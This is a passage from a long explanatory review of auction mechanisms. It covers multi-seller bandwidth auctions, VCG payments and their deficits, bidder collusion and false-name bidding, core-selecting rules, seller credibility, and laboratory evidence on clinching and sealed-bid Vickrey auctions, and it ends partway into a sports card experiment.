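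The paper also defines a truthful price inconsistently. One lemma uses the buyer's marginal value at the quantity bought from a single seller, and a later proposition uses the marginal value at the total quantity bought. For the firm buying 25 units from each of two sellers, the first definition gives 11.25 and the second gives 7.50. Only the second is correct for perfect substitutes.

In their November 2025 paper, Blazek and Harris instead have buyers fill their orders from the cheapest seller first. They sketch an argument that this is an ε-best reply but leave the formal proof for later. A month later, Blazek (2025), in *Decentralized Auction Solutions for Dynamic, Networked Markets*, a doctoral dissertation, gave a proof along these lines:

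1. Sort the rivals' bids at all the sellers the buyer can use by price.
2. Starting with the cheapest, take units for as long as they are worth more than they cost.
3. Reduce the total by ε/θ′(0), and bid the marginal value at that new total everywhere.

By the theorem, no other set of bids can beat this one by more than ε. This assumes that the buyer knows the rivals' current bids at every seller it can use, that those bids stay fixed, and that messages arrive without delay. The buyer doesn't need to know anything about other sellers.

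The dissertation's last chapter nevertheless lists the existence of an ε-best reply across several auctions as still unproved, which contradicts the theorem. A lemma supporting the theorem also wrongly states that a buyer's payments to all its sellers always add up to the area under the combined schedule. In the two-seller example, the area up to 53 units is 191, but buying 40 units from seller 1 and 13 from seller 2 costs 219. The payments equal the area only if the buyer fills its order from the cheapest units.

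The theorem still holds after this correction. For any given total, buying the cheapest units first costs exactly the area, and no other way of buying that total costs less. The argument for a single auction then applies, so the bid in step 3 is within ε of the best possible.

An appendix to the chapter that contains the theorem proves that, in a single auction, adding up what each rival loses, valued at that rival's price, gives the same payment as the area under the staircase. Lazar and Semret had called this "readily apparent" and left out the proof.

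Bid fees could change the reply. In the two-seller example, using seller 2 as well as seller 1 saves the firm 80, so a second fee of 5 is worth paying. If the saving were smaller, the firm might prefer to deal with only one seller. Blazek discusses a fee that rises with the number of sellers a buyer uses but assumes a single fixed fee in the proofs.

### Does the whole market settle?

Even if each buyer has a good reply, the market might not have an equilibrium. Lazar and Semret's proof requires that a small change in the rivals' bids cause only a small change in a buyer's reply. With substitutes, the total a buyer wants changes gradually, but its split between sellers can change abruptly. If units cost 4.00 at one seller and 4.01 at another, the buyer orders from the first. If the first price rises to 4.02, the buyer may move the whole order to the second. The proof's fixed-point argument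 therefore doesn't apply directly.

An equilibrium still exists. In it, each buyer asks each seller for exactly what it would receive in the most valuable division possible, given which buyers can reach which sellers, and bids its marginal value. It pays only the reserve price for those units. Taking a unit from another buyer would cost it at least as much as the unit is worth to it, since otherwise the division wouldn't be the most valuable one. This is the multi-seller version of the equilibrium in which everyone pays only the reserve price.

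Blazek and Harris's argument that repeated bidding must lead to an equilibrium is incomplete. They reason that each new bid raises its sender's utility by at least a fixed amount and that the number of possible states is finite. But a new bid can hurt other buyers by more than it helps the sender, as in a single auction, so the market could in principle return to an earlier state. They also speculate that at least one series of improving bids leads to equilibrium from any starting point. In the dissertation, Blazek states convergence only as a conjecture.

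Blazek and Harris use "influence sets" to trace how a change at one seller spreads. A seller's first influence set contains every seller that shares a buyer with it. The next adds the sellers that share a buyer with any of those, and so on until there are none left to add. Blazek and Harris call a set saturated if nobody in it can gain by changing a bid.

A lemma in the 2021 paper describes how prices compare within a saturated set. Suppose one buyer buys from sellers J and K, while a second buys only from K. According to the lemma, the second buyer's bid price is lower than J's reserve price. If so, the first buyer could save money by taking some of the second buyer's units at K and buying less from J. The lemma therefore doesn't fit buyers who look for the cheapest units.

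### Local harm and market-wide harm

With one seller, the PSP charge can miss harm to rivals because they have already cut their requests. With several sellers, the charge can also be inaccurate because rivals move to other sellers' auctions.

Suppose two sellers each have 10 units and no reserve price, and every bidder wants 10 units. X values units at 8 each and holds all of seller 1's. Y values them at 3 each and holds all of seller 2's. A newcomer who values units at 10 each then arrives. X can buy from either seller, but the newcomer can buy only from seller 1, and Y only from seller 2.

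| Stage | Seller 1's units | Seller 2's units | Newcomer pays | X pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer arrives | X | Y | – | 0 |
| The newcomer outbids X | Newcomer | Y | 80 | 0 |
| X moves to seller 2 | Newcomer | X | 0 | 30 |

At first, seller 1 charges the newcomer 80, the full value of the units to X. X then outbids Y at seller 2 and withdraws its bid from seller 1. The newcomer is now the only bidder at seller 1, so its charge falls to zero.

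The newcomer causes a loss of 30, which neither charge matches. Without the newcomer, X and Y would have units worth 80 + 30 = 110 to them. When it takes part, X still has units worth 80, but Y has none. The charge of 80 is too high because X can buy elsewhere, and the charge of zero is too low because Y's loss happens in an auction that seller 1 can't see. X's charge of 30 is correct because Y would have kept its units if X hadn't taken part.

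Seller 1 could collect the right amount by setting a reserve price of 3. But it would have to know what the units are worth to Y, which never bids there. If Y could reach seller 1, it might move its bid there after losing to X. Y would still win nothing, but its bid of 3 per unit would raise the newcomer's charge to 30.

Blazek distinguishes between a local externality cost, which is a buyer's charge at one seller, and a global one, which is its total charge across the sellers it uses, not across the whole market. The newcomer uses only one seller, so its local and global costs are both 80 at first and both zero later. Blazek concludes that the exclusion-compensation principle still correctly prices the harm each buyer causes when there are several auctions. But the supporting lemma adds up local charges and doesn't account for harm passed from the newcomer to X and then to Y.

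In some markets, the local auctions have enough information to set VCG payments. *Auction-based Bandwidth Allocation Mechanisms for Wireless Future Internet* (2010) studies tiered wireless networks, with an auction for each network. Under its rules, each auction can calculate the "global" social opportunity cost. The auctions can therefore charge VCG payments without being rerun for each winner, and the overall result is efficient.

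### How much overlap brings prices together?

If enough buyers can use more than one seller, separate auctions begin to behave like a single market. In one of Blazek's simulations, two sellers offer 1,000 and 2,000 units, both with a reserve price of 6. Buyers have linear marginal values and take turns sending ε-best replies, with ε = 5. When each buyer can use only one seller, the average bid price is higher at the smaller seller. The gap narrows as more buyers gain access to both sellers and nearly disappears when about 35 percent have it. Trials with other randomly drawn buyers gave the same pattern, but the prices met at somewhat different points.

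A calculation suggests why about a third is enough. Suppose half of the buyers start at each seller. At a single price that sells all 3,000 units, each half would want about 1,500, but the smaller seller has only 1,000, so a third of its demand has to move to the larger seller. If fewer than a third of the buyers can move, the smaller seller's price stays higher. Once a third can move, giving more buyers a choice makes little difference to prices.

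Another simulation has four sellers in a row and 400 buyers, with 100 starting at each seller. The sellers have 500, 2,000, 500 and 2,000 units and a reserve price of 10. Blazek varies the percentage of each seller's buyers who can also bid at the seller next door. As this percentage rises, all four prices move closer together, including those of the first and last sellers, which have no buyers in common when overlap is moderate. The same happens with supplies of 500, 2,500, 500 and 1,500 units.

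Prices can differ widely between isolated sellers. If these buyers' valuations come from the ranges in Lazar and Semret's simulations, 100 buyers competing for 500 units should push the price to about 15, while 100 buyers competing for 2,000 units should pay at most about 10.6 per unit. A fully connected market would clear at about 12.4.

At that price, the first seller's buyers would want about 1,250 units, so 60 percent of their demand would have to move to the neighboring seller. This threshold is much higher than in the two-seller market because the first seller's supply falls much further short of its buyers' demand.

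When bids are truthful, equal bid prices mean that buyers at different sellers have the same marginal value, so moving units between these buyers can't raise total value. The buyers can still pay different amounts, as in a single auction.

Blazek and Harris report a similar pattern in a smaller market, but the dissertation's simulations are better evidence because the paper's results are inconsistent with its setup. Eight buyers compete for 60 units at one seller and 40 at the other, and no buyer's marginal value is supposed to exceed 20. Yet when 40 percent of the buyers use both sellers, the reported clearing prices are 30.08 and 28.60, and one buyer's plotted marginal value starts at about 66. At least some of the results must come from different valuations. The paper also attributes the higher price at the larger seller to its larger supply, although a larger supply should normally lower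 the price.

### Payments between network operators

Independent network operators face a further difficulty because they have to carry each other's traffic and have their own costs. If the VCG mechanism treats the operators as bidders, it has to pay each operator for its contribution, and those payments can total more than the senders pay.

Suppose a sender values a connection at 10, and the only path crosses two networks, each of which spends 2 to carry the traffic. The sender pays 4, the cost it imposes on the networks. Each network receives what the others gain from its participation. Since the connection requires both networks, that gain is the sender's value of 10 minus the other network's cost of 2, or 8. The scheme therefore pays out 16 but collects only 4.

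Competition reduces the deficit but does not eliminate it. If another operator could carry the traffic by itself at a cost of 7, losing either of the original networks would reduce the others' gain from 8 to 3. Each network would then receive 5, so the scheme would pay out 10 and still collect only 4.

Maillé and Tuffin (2007), in *Why VCG auctions can hardly be applied*, find that these auctions run a deficit both for traffic between internet operators and in ad hoc networks, where users' devices relay each other's messages. The payments to relays exceed the charges to senders, so a regulator would have to keep adding money, which they think is unlikely to happen. Vickrey's proposed public agency would have run the same kind of deficit.

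Tran and Tuffin, in *A distributed auction-based algorithm to allocate bandwidth over paths*, add that the operators can't calculate the VCG result in a decentralized way. The paper proposes a different auction in which payments balance and the participants can work out allocations and charges without a central authority. By Holmström's theorem, a scheme with balanced payments generally can't be fully efficient and also make honest bidding a dominant strategy.

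## Who can still gain by cheating, and what does the seller earn?

In the VCG mechanism, no bidder can gain by lying alone, but bidders can gain by lying together, and the seller can also gain by lying. With identical units and marginal values that never rise, winners can agree to withhold their losing bids. Losers can also raise their bids together, or one bidder can use several names, but these two tricks work only if some bidder values a package at more than the sum of its parts.

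### When winners withhold their losing bids

In the earlier four-unit sale, A won two units and paid 10, B won one and paid 5, and C won one and paid 6. Those payments were calculated entirely from losing bids. Suppose the three agree to bid only for the units they expect to win, so that A bids 10 and 8, B bids 9 and C bids 7. They win the same units as before but pay nothing, so revenue falls from 21 to zero.

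Nobody gains by breaking this agreement. If B also submits its true bid of 6 for a second unit, A and C pay more, but B still pays nothing. To win that second unit, B would have to outbid C and pay 7 for a unit it values at 6. PSP bidders can reach the same kind of zero-revenue outcome without any agreement.

The trick also works with different items. In an example from *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), two bidders win one item each and pay 8. If each bids only for its favorite item, both pay nothing.

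In a single-item auction, a ring of bidders can let its strongest member bid honestly while the others bid below the reserve price. Marshall and Marx explain in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009) that the others have no reason to cheat on the ring, because the strongest member would outbid them anyway. They add that more than half of the criminal restraint-of-trade cases that the US Justice Department's antitrust division filed between 1982 and 1988 involved auction markets.

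Marshall and Marx suggest that sellers reveal less about who is bidding. In many bidding rings, the winner pays the other members afterward. If the seller doesn't publish the registered bidders' identities, a member may be able to win under another name and avoid paying the others. But secrecy makes it easier for a corrupt auctioneer to cheat, although automating the auction can reduce that risk.

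### When losing bidders raise their bids together

Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two spectrum licenses. A large company would pay up to $2 billion for the pair but nothing for one license. Two small companies would each pay up to $0.5 billion for one. If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins both and pays $1 billion.

Suppose the small companies each bid $2 billion instead. They win one license each and pay nothing, because each company's false bid makes the other's payment zero. According to the bids, the other bidders get $2 billion of value when a small company takes part, and they could get no more if the seller removed it. The false bids also halve the total value, from $2 billion to $1 billion.

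A small company that tried this alone would lose money. If only one of the two bid $2 billion, both would still win, but the one that lied would pay $1.5 billion for a license worth $0.5 billion to it.

The trick stops working if the large company would pay $1 billion for each license separately. Each small company would then displace a $1 billion bid and have to pay that much. When marginal values never rise, the units one group member takes can raise the price of the remaining units for the other members but never lower it.

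### When one bidder uses several names

If a single small company valued the two licenses at $0.5 billion each, it could register under two names, bid $2 billion under each, and win both licenses for free.

A bidder can also gain by bidding under a second name, even without exaggerating its values. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values each of two items at 7, while a rival would pay 12 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Under one name, the first bidder pays 12 for both items. If it instead uses two names and bids 7 for one item under each, it pays 12 − 7 = 5 per name, or 10 in total.

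With identical units and falling marginal values, a bidder doesn't gain by bidding under extra names. If A splits its bids in the four-unit sale between two names, it wins one unit under each name and pays 6 for each, the highest losing bid, so its total bill rises from 10 to 12. This is the reverse of the earlier merger between B and C, which lowered their combined bill.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, bidders cannot profit by using false names, nor can losers by bidding jointly. The condition is also necessary if bidders' possible valuations include all those in which a package is worth the sum of its items' separate values. For identical units, the condition means that each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

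Changing the payment rule can't solve the general problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no efficient auction for packages can always make it best to bid honestly under one name. The numbers in their example show why:

1. Suppose two bidders want one item each, at 7, and a rival would pay 12 for the pair. An efficient auction serves the two. It can't charge either of them more than about 5, because a bidder who claimed a value just above 5 would still have to win and couldn't be charged more than it claimed.
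2. A single bidder who values each item at 7 therefore can't pay more than about 10 for both. Otherwise, it would use two names.
3. But a bidder who values each item at only 5.5 should lose to the rival, since 11 is less than 12. By claiming 7 for each, it could win both and pay about 10.

Bidders can also use several names for other purposes. Marshall and Marx describe Russian auctions of oil and gas leases that could go ahead only if at least two bidders had registered. Many auctions with exactly two registered bidders ended after a single bid, and many of the bidders in these auctions never won a lease. Some companies appear to have registered twice or had an agent register for them.

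A related trick is to buy competitors' items before the auction. Deng (2023), in *Essays on Speculation, Joint Bidding, and Dynamic Entry in Auctions*, studies a buyer who wants one item and a speculator who first offers to buy every potential seller's item. If the buyer then holds a second-price auction, the right offer always gives the speculator an expected profit, because the remaining sellers still bid honestly. In a first-price auction, the remaining sellers bid more aggressively, which can make the scheme unprofitable.

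### When could the seller make a better deal?

Economists use the core to judge whether the seller's revenue is too low. An outcome is in the core if no group that includes the seller could make all its members better off by trading only within the group.

Suppose the two small companies really value one license at $2 billion each. The VCG mechanism then gives each a license for free. But the seller and the large company would both prefer to trade the pair for $1 billion, so this outcome isn't in the core. If one of the small companies dropped out, revenue would rise from zero to $2 billion, so the seller could be better off turning a bidder away.

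The earlier two-unit sale shows where the problem comes from. X would pay 8 for one unit, Y would pay 3 for one, and Z would pay 10 for the pair. X and Y win, for a total value of 11. If either one were absent, the best total would be 10, so the VCG mechanism gives each a profit of 1. If both were absent, the best total would still be 10, so together they add only 1 but keep 2. X pays 7 and Y pays 2, so the seller receives 9, which is less than the 10 Z offered.

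Ausubel and Milgrom prove that a bidder's VCG profit is the highest profit it can get in any core outcome. If a bidder kept more than it added to the total value, everyone else could do better without it. The VCG outcome is in the core if all bidders can receive their maximum in the same core outcome; otherwise, the seller earns less than in any core outcome.

The VCG outcome is in the core whichever bidders turn up if and only if a bidder never adds more value to a group after other bidders join it. The example violates this condition because X adds nothing to a sale with only Z, but adds 1 when Y is there too. When the units are identical and marginal values never rise, the condition holds, so the VCG outcome is always in the core.

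### Charging enough to satisfy the core

A seller can use a core-selecting payment rule, which raises the VCG payments until, according to the bids, no group could make a better deal. In the example, X and Y would have to pay at least 10 between them. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (Karaca and Kamgarpour, 2018) studies a rule of this kind that leaves the bidders the largest possible total gain and breaks ties by staying close to the VCG payments. Under this rule, X would pay 7.50 and Y 2.50.

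Bidding honestly is then no longer a dominant strategy. If X reports a value of 7.01 instead of 8, it still wins, but its payment falls to about 7, while Y's rises to about 3. Y has the same incentive to underreport. But if X reports 7.01 and Y reports 2.01, their bids add up to only 9.02, so Z wins the pair and total value falls from 11 to 10.

Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that a bidder who lies under a core-selecting rule can gain at most its VCG profit minus its profit under that rule. For X, this limit is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Among core-selecting rules, theirs minimizes the sum of these maximum gains. Pay-as-bid is also core-selecting, but it would let X and Y gain up to 1 each.

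Core-selecting rules prevent losing bidders from profiting by colluding. They also prevent a bidder from using false names to earn more than its honest VCG profit. They can't stop every kind of collusion, because all the bidders can still agree to bid less.

### Buying electricity reserves

Grid operators use auctions to buy reserves, power that plants keep available in case supply falls short. The VCG mechanism pays each winner its bid plus the amount by which its offer lowers the operator's total cost.

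*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an operator needs 800 megawatts. One plant can supply 400 for $100, a second can supply 400 for $400, and a third offers all 800 for $600 but won't supply less. The first two win and receive $200 and $500. If they both bid zero instead, they receive $600 each. A company whose true cost for 800 megawatts was above $600 would lose if it bid honestly, but it could pose as two plants and bid zero for both.

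The third plant's all-or-nothing offer causes the problem. If it also offers 400 megawatts for $300, the first two plants earn only $300 each by bidding zero, and the second one loses $100. Karaca and colleagues prove that when the operator buys a single type of power and every supplier's marginal cost rises with output, the VCG mechanism prevents losing bidders from profiting by colluding and any bidder from profiting by bidding under false names.

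When there are several types, rising marginal costs aren't enough to stop bidders from gaining by cheating together. Suppose the operator needs 100 megawatts each of types B and C, but 100 megawatts of type A can replace both. One plant offers A for $500. The cheapest offers for B and C are $350 and $250, and there is a second offer of $400 for each. The plant offering A wins and receives $600. If the cheaper B and C plants both bid zero, they win and receive $400 each. Their total of $800 is $200 more than their combined costs of $600.

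Switzerland's reserve market has a similar structure. Karaca and Kamgarpour took the bids from one week of its 2014 auction, which used pay-as-bid, and calculated what the operator would owe under each rule:

| Payment rule | Total (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 2.293 |
| Core-selecting | 2.437 |
| VCG | 2.529 |

The core-selecting total is 92,000 francs below the VCG total. If the bids were the plants' true costs, this difference would also be the sum of what each plant could gain by misstating its cost while the others bid truthfully. But the plants had a reason to bid above their costs in the real auction, so the table doesn't show what the operator would have paid if it had changed the rule.

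Checking every possible group of the 67 bidders would be impossible in practice, so Karaca and Kamgarpour start with trial payments, find the group with the strongest objection, adjust the payments and repeat. They had to account for only four groups, and the calculation took about 11 minutes, compared with almost 10 for the VCG payments.

### Can bidders trust the seller?

A seller that sees the bids before announcing the payments can invent a losing bid. In the 100-unit example, the sixth firm honestly bids 10 for every unit and pays 260 for its 70 units. The rival bidding 12 pays 300 for the other 30. If the seller adds a fake bid for 100 units at 9.99, both firms still get the same number of units, but the sixth firm's bill rises to 699.30 and the seller's revenue rises from 560 to 999.30. The sixth firm can't detect the fraud from its own bill, because a real rival could have made the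 same bid.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the seller has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. They study auctions that maximize expected revenue, where only winners pay and bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible one with sealed bids, and the ascending auction is the only credible one in which honesty is a dominant strategy. No auction of this kind therefore combines sealed bids, dominant-strategy honesty and credibility.

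A fake bid can't raise what the winner pays in a first-price auction, because the winner pays its own bid. In an ascending auction, the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder would go, so a fake bid might drive that bidder out and lose the sale.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that a seller with private information of its own can gain by manipulating the timing and the reserve price, even in a first-price auction. With such a seller, no sealed-bid auction can be both credible and revenue-maximizing, but an ascending auction still can.

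Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, extend Akbarpour and Li's result to capacity that users share, such as a network's bandwidth. In the cases they calculate, inventing bids earns the operator an extra 0.9 to 2.2 percent of the total value. This moves money to the operator without reducing that value. In their setting, the clinching auction is credible and honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but the auction doesn't maximize revenue.

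One solution is for the operator to publish the bids, or for everyone to commit to sealed bids that are revealed later. The bidders also need a list of genuine participants, or the operator could publish a fake bid. Another solution is to give the auction revenue to someone other than the operator. Lovén and colleagues find that this protection fails if the operator has even a small stake in the revenue. It also doesn't stop a supplier who receives a share of the payments from understating its capacity in order to raise prices.

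### When sellers have private costs too

The VCG payments to network operators with private costs could add up to more than the senders paid. This can also happen with only one buyer and one seller.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and supplying it costs a seller 4. The buyer pays 4, the cost it imposes on the seller, and the seller receives 10, the benefit it gives the buyer, so an outsider has to provide the missing 6. Trade creates a gain of only 6, but each side needs to receive the whole gain to want exactly the efficient trades.

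Competition reduces the deficit here too. Suppose three buyers value one item each at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 7. The efficient outcome is two trades. Each winning buyer pays 6 and each winning seller receives 7, so the deficit is 1 per trade, or 2 in total.

A fixed price of 7 would balance the budget in the one-buyer case and give both sides a reason to be honest about whether they accept it. But if the buyer's value were 6.50, they wouldn't trade, even though trading would create a gain of 2.50. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if it isn't certain in advance that trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can always produce efficient trades without outside money, even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium.

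Karaca and Kamgarpour show that the problem also arises in power exchanges, where participants trade varying quantities over a network. In one example, the VCG mechanism runs a deficit of $34.80, while their core-selecting rule balances the budget exactly. They prove that core-selecting rules never run a deficit. In the one-buyer case, their rule would set a price of 7, halfway between the value and the cost. Because that price would depend on the bids, the buyer could lower it by claiming a value just above 4.

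Another option is to give up the least valuable trade. With three buyers and three sellers, the buyer at 10 would trade with the seller at 3. The buyer would pay 8 and the seller would receive 5, which are the bids of the excluded pair. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy and the operator keeps 3, but the excluded pair's trade, also worth 3, does not happen.

### How much does the seller earn?

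No auction that always divides the good efficiently and charges losers nothing earns more on average than the VCG mechanism. Ausubel and Milgrom present this result, which holds when bidders draw their values independently and the set of possible valuations is smoothly connected, as in Holmström's theorem. A seller who wants more revenue must therefore accept some inefficiency, usually by setting a reserve price that leaves some units unsold.

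The best reserve depends on the distribution of bidders' values, which the seller may not know. In 1996, Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed that attracting more bidders can be just as good as setting the best reserve. Suppose a seller has one item and one potential buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best fixed price is 50, which earns 25 on average. With a second buyer of the same kind, a second-price auction without a reserve earns about 33.

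Bulow and Klemperer's result also covers a sale of m identical units to at least m buyers who want one unit each. Adding m buyers is enough for a VCG auction to match the highest revenue possible from the original group. The result requires the distribution of buyers' values to be "regular", which roughly means that the extra revenue from serving one more buyer falls as the seller serves more of them.

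Sometimes all m extra buyers are necessary. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Babaioff, Feng and Luo, 2026) gives an example in which most values are low but a few are extremely high. The revenue-maximizing seller charges the highest possible price and on average sells only about a third of a unit. The VCG auction sells every unit at much lower prices, so it needs many more buyers to earn as much.

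The seller needs far fewer extra buyers if very high values are rarer. Babaioff and colleagues study distributions with a monotone hazard rate, under which very high values become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution. In a large market with as many units as buyers, the seller needs only about 44 percent more buyers, rather than 100 percent. If there are half as many units as buyers, about 4 percent more is enough to reach 99.99 percent of the maximum revenue.

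The seller can also cap the number of units it sells, without knowing the distribution. A cap doesn't help the seller match the maximum revenue exactly. But if the seller accepts 80 percent of the maximum, a cap reduces the extra buyers it needs from 34 percent to 16 percent in a large market with as many units as buyers and a monotone hazard rate.

### Why are Vickrey auctions rare?

Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn asked this question in a 1990 article. One of their answers, Ausubel and Milgrom report, was that bidders don't want to reveal their true values. The clinching auction reduces this problem. Public anger over a winner's low price can also lead a government to cancel or renegotiate a sale.

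Ausubel and Milgrom consider privacy a less fundamental problem than low revenue or collusion. Encryption makes it possible to check an auction's result without revealing the bids. Many people also tell online auction sites the most they are willing to pay and let the site bid for them, so privacy concerns don't always deter bidders.

Another common objection is complexity, since listing a value for every possible package can be difficult. Ausubel and Milgrom reply that buyers have used other kinds of package auctions for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London, so they think complexity can't be the whole explanation. When the items for sale may not be substitutes, they think the risk of very low revenue is enough to rule out the VCG mechanism in most practical cases.

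## What has happened with real bidders and working systems?

In laboratory experiments, people often misstate their values in sealed multi-unit Vickrey auctions, even though honesty is a dominant strategy. They bid much more honestly in Ausubel's clinching auction, where they can watch their rivals drop out. Programmers can write software that bids honestly, so in computer systems the harder problem is calculating the payments fast enough. Researchers have calculated them fast enough for a server with a few hundred clients, but they tested this with artificial bids.

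### One person against computers

Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Behavior in Multi-unit Demand Auctions*, tested whether people notice how a payment rule changes their best bid. Each participant, a student in Pittsburgh, wanted two units and valued each at the same random amount, up to $7.50. The seller had two units. The student bid against three or five computers, knowing that each would bid its true value for one unit.

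If both units sell at the third-highest bid, a student does best by bidding full value for one unit and zero for the other. Bidding full value for both reduces expected earnings by about a third. Under the clinching rule, a student does best by bidding full value for both.

The students responded to the difference. In the last 12 auctions, Kagel and Levin found that 61 percent of second-unit bids in the sealed single-price auctions were more than five cents below value. In the clinching auctions, only 21 percent were that low. This figure leaves out units the students won, because winners never had to show how high they would have bid. Four of the 27 students in the clinching auctions made more than half of these low bids.

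In the clinching auctions, 85 percent of students earned within 5 percent of the most they could have expected, compared with 47 percent when a rising clock set a single price and 14 percent in the sealed single-price auctions.

Despite these results, the students may not have understood the clinching rule. Kagel and Levin point out that people tend to reveal their full demand anyway. Even in the sealed single-price auctions, about one student in seven bid close to full value for both units and gave up a third of their potential earnings. The clinching auction may do well partly because it rewards this habit.

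The sealed single-price auctions also earned more than the clinching auctions, although theory predicted they would earn less. About a third of the students in the single-price auctions regularly bid more than a unit was worth to them. Without those students, the two formats earned about the same.

### Does an open auction work better than sealed bids?

That experiment didn't include a sealed-bid Vickrey auction, but Kagel and Levin (2006), in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, compared one with two versions of the clinching auction. In one version, the screen showed every dropout and every clinched unit immediately. In the other, bidders learned nothing until the auction ended. If everyone bids honestly, all three formats give the same result.

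Each auction had four bidders, who each wanted up to two units. They took part in 36 auctions, with two units for sale in the first and last 12 and three in the middle 12. The table shows how often people bid honestly for the unit they valued more, again leaving out units they won. A sealed bid counts as honest if it was within about 13 cents of the true value, and a clock bid if the person dropped out at the price step just above or below that value. Efficiency is the share of the highest possible total value that the auction achieved.

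| Format | Honest bids, first 12 | Honest bids, last 12 | Efficiency, first 12 | Efficiency, last 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid Vickrey | 17.5% | 23.3% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Clinching, dropouts hidden | 43.0% | 57.1% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Clinching, dropouts shown | 82.8% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

Most of the dishonest sealed bids were too high. In the first 12 auctions, bidders paid more than the unit was worth to them for 29 percent of the higher-valued units they won. Compared with honest bidding, the bidders together earned about $1.47 less per auction, and the seller earned $0.86 more. The other $0.61 was lost because some units went to bidders who valued them less than others did.

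The efficiency figures look close together because efficiency would be about 92 percent even if people bid random amounts below their values.

The evidence for showing dropouts comes from one session with 16 people, and only eight of them stayed for the last 12 auctions. Kagel and Levin found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with computer rivals. Manelli, Sefton and Wilner also saw overbidding in sealed auctions and more honest bidding in clinching auctions, but they found no difference in efficiency. Kagel and Levin suspect this was because Manelli's team ran fewer auctions and allowed only six possible values.

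### Why do people miss a dominant strategy?

Bidding was most honest in the format that let bidders see each other drop out, even though it had the weakest theoretical guarantee. Honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy once bidders have that information.

A sealed auction gives people little chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who values a unit at $5 and bids $6 loses money only if the price falls between $5 and $6.

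In the 2001 study's sealed single-price auctions, bidding one's true value for the first unit is also a dominant strategy. Of the first-unit overbids in these auctions, 56 percent caused no loss against three computer bidders and 68 percent caused none against five. Many students kept overbidding even though the instructions had warned them that it could only cost them money.

In a clinching auction, the bidder sees the price pass $5. Any unit they clinch after that is certain to lose them money.

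Another possible explanation is that deciding whether to stay in at a clock's current price is easier than choosing a number to bid. Ronald Harstad tested this by giving people a list of prices for a single item and asking which ones they would accept. Their bids still varied widely around their values, so the easier decision wasn't enough to get them to bid what the item was worth to them.

Kagel and Levin then ran a single-item clock auction that hid the dropouts but stopped as soon as only one bidder was left, so anyone who won after the price passed their value always lost money. The 13 participants overbid fairly often at first but had almost stopped by the last 15 auctions. In ordinary clock auctions, where people see the dropouts, they learn not to overbid almost immediately.

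The wording of the instructions also affects how people bid. In an earlier experiment by Kagel, Kinross and Levin, people bid against three computers in a clinching auction with hidden dropouts. When the instructions used the language of sealed bids, 47 percent of bids were more than 25 cents too high and 17 percent were more than 25 cents too low. When the instructions talked about "clinching" units, 19 percent were too high and 34 percent were too low. The rules were the same both times, so anyone who had recognized the dominant strategy would have had no reason to bid differently.

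Extra information may not help if people overlook it. In the 2001 study, Kagel and Levin told some students the second-highest value among the computer bidders before they placed sealed bids. This is the most useful fact a clock auction reveals, but many students seemed to ignore it. Another group did better when the number appeared in yellow next to where they entered their bids and they had to write it down.

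Before these experiments, Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow had warned the US Federal Communications Commission that even PhD students had trouble understanding a description of the multi-unit Vickrey auction.

### Two people who meet repeatedly

Human bidders, unlike computer rivals, can agree to hold back. In *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Engelmann and Grimm (2009) paired students in Berlin and Zurich and had each pair compete for two units ten times under the same rules. Each student valued both units equally, at a random whole number up to 100. Ten pairs tried each format, except pay-as-bid, which had nine.

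| Format | Efficiency, first five | Efficiency, last five | Revenue compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinching | 91.4% | 99.6% | 85% |
| Sealed-bid Vickrey | 92.4% | 94.2% | 96% |
| Pay-as-bid | 95.3% | 97.8% | 111% |
| Single price, sealed | 93.5% | 92.2% | 107% |
| Single price, rising clock | 88.5% | 86.6% | 69% |

The revenue predictions assume honest bidding, except in the pay-as-bid format, where the best bid is half one's value.

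In the sealed Vickrey auction, 40 percent of first-unit bids were within one point of the true value, and almost as many were above that range. The average overbid was less than one point. In the clinching auction, 71 percent of the first-unit bids that Engelmann and Grimm could observe were within one point of the true value.

Some bidders still reduced their demand in the clinching auction by dropping out early on one or both units, apparently hoping their partner would reciprocate. This rarely worked, and they stopped trying after a few rounds, which is why efficiency rose so much. In the single-price clock auction, three of the ten pairs almost always dropped one unit each at a price of zero and got the other for free.

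No participant gave answers in a questionnaire afterward that suggested they knew this was an equilibrium. Several had simply tried to cooperate and noticed that it worked better in some formats than in others.

In the last five rounds, the clinching auction was significantly more efficient than pay-as-bid and both single-price formats. Its lead over the sealed Vickrey auction looks large but wasn't statistically significant, with only ten pairs in each format. The clinching auction also earned the seller less than any sealed format. Engelmann and Grimm conclude that revenue depended mainly on whether the auction was open or sealed, and less on the pricing rule.

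### Selling sports cards

Sports card dealers and collectors have more experience with auctions than most students do. At a card show in Orlando in June 1998, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, ran 164 auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. Half used a single price and half used sealed Vickrey payments. Everyone bid in only one auction, with their own money. These are the averages for the cards worth about $70 each:

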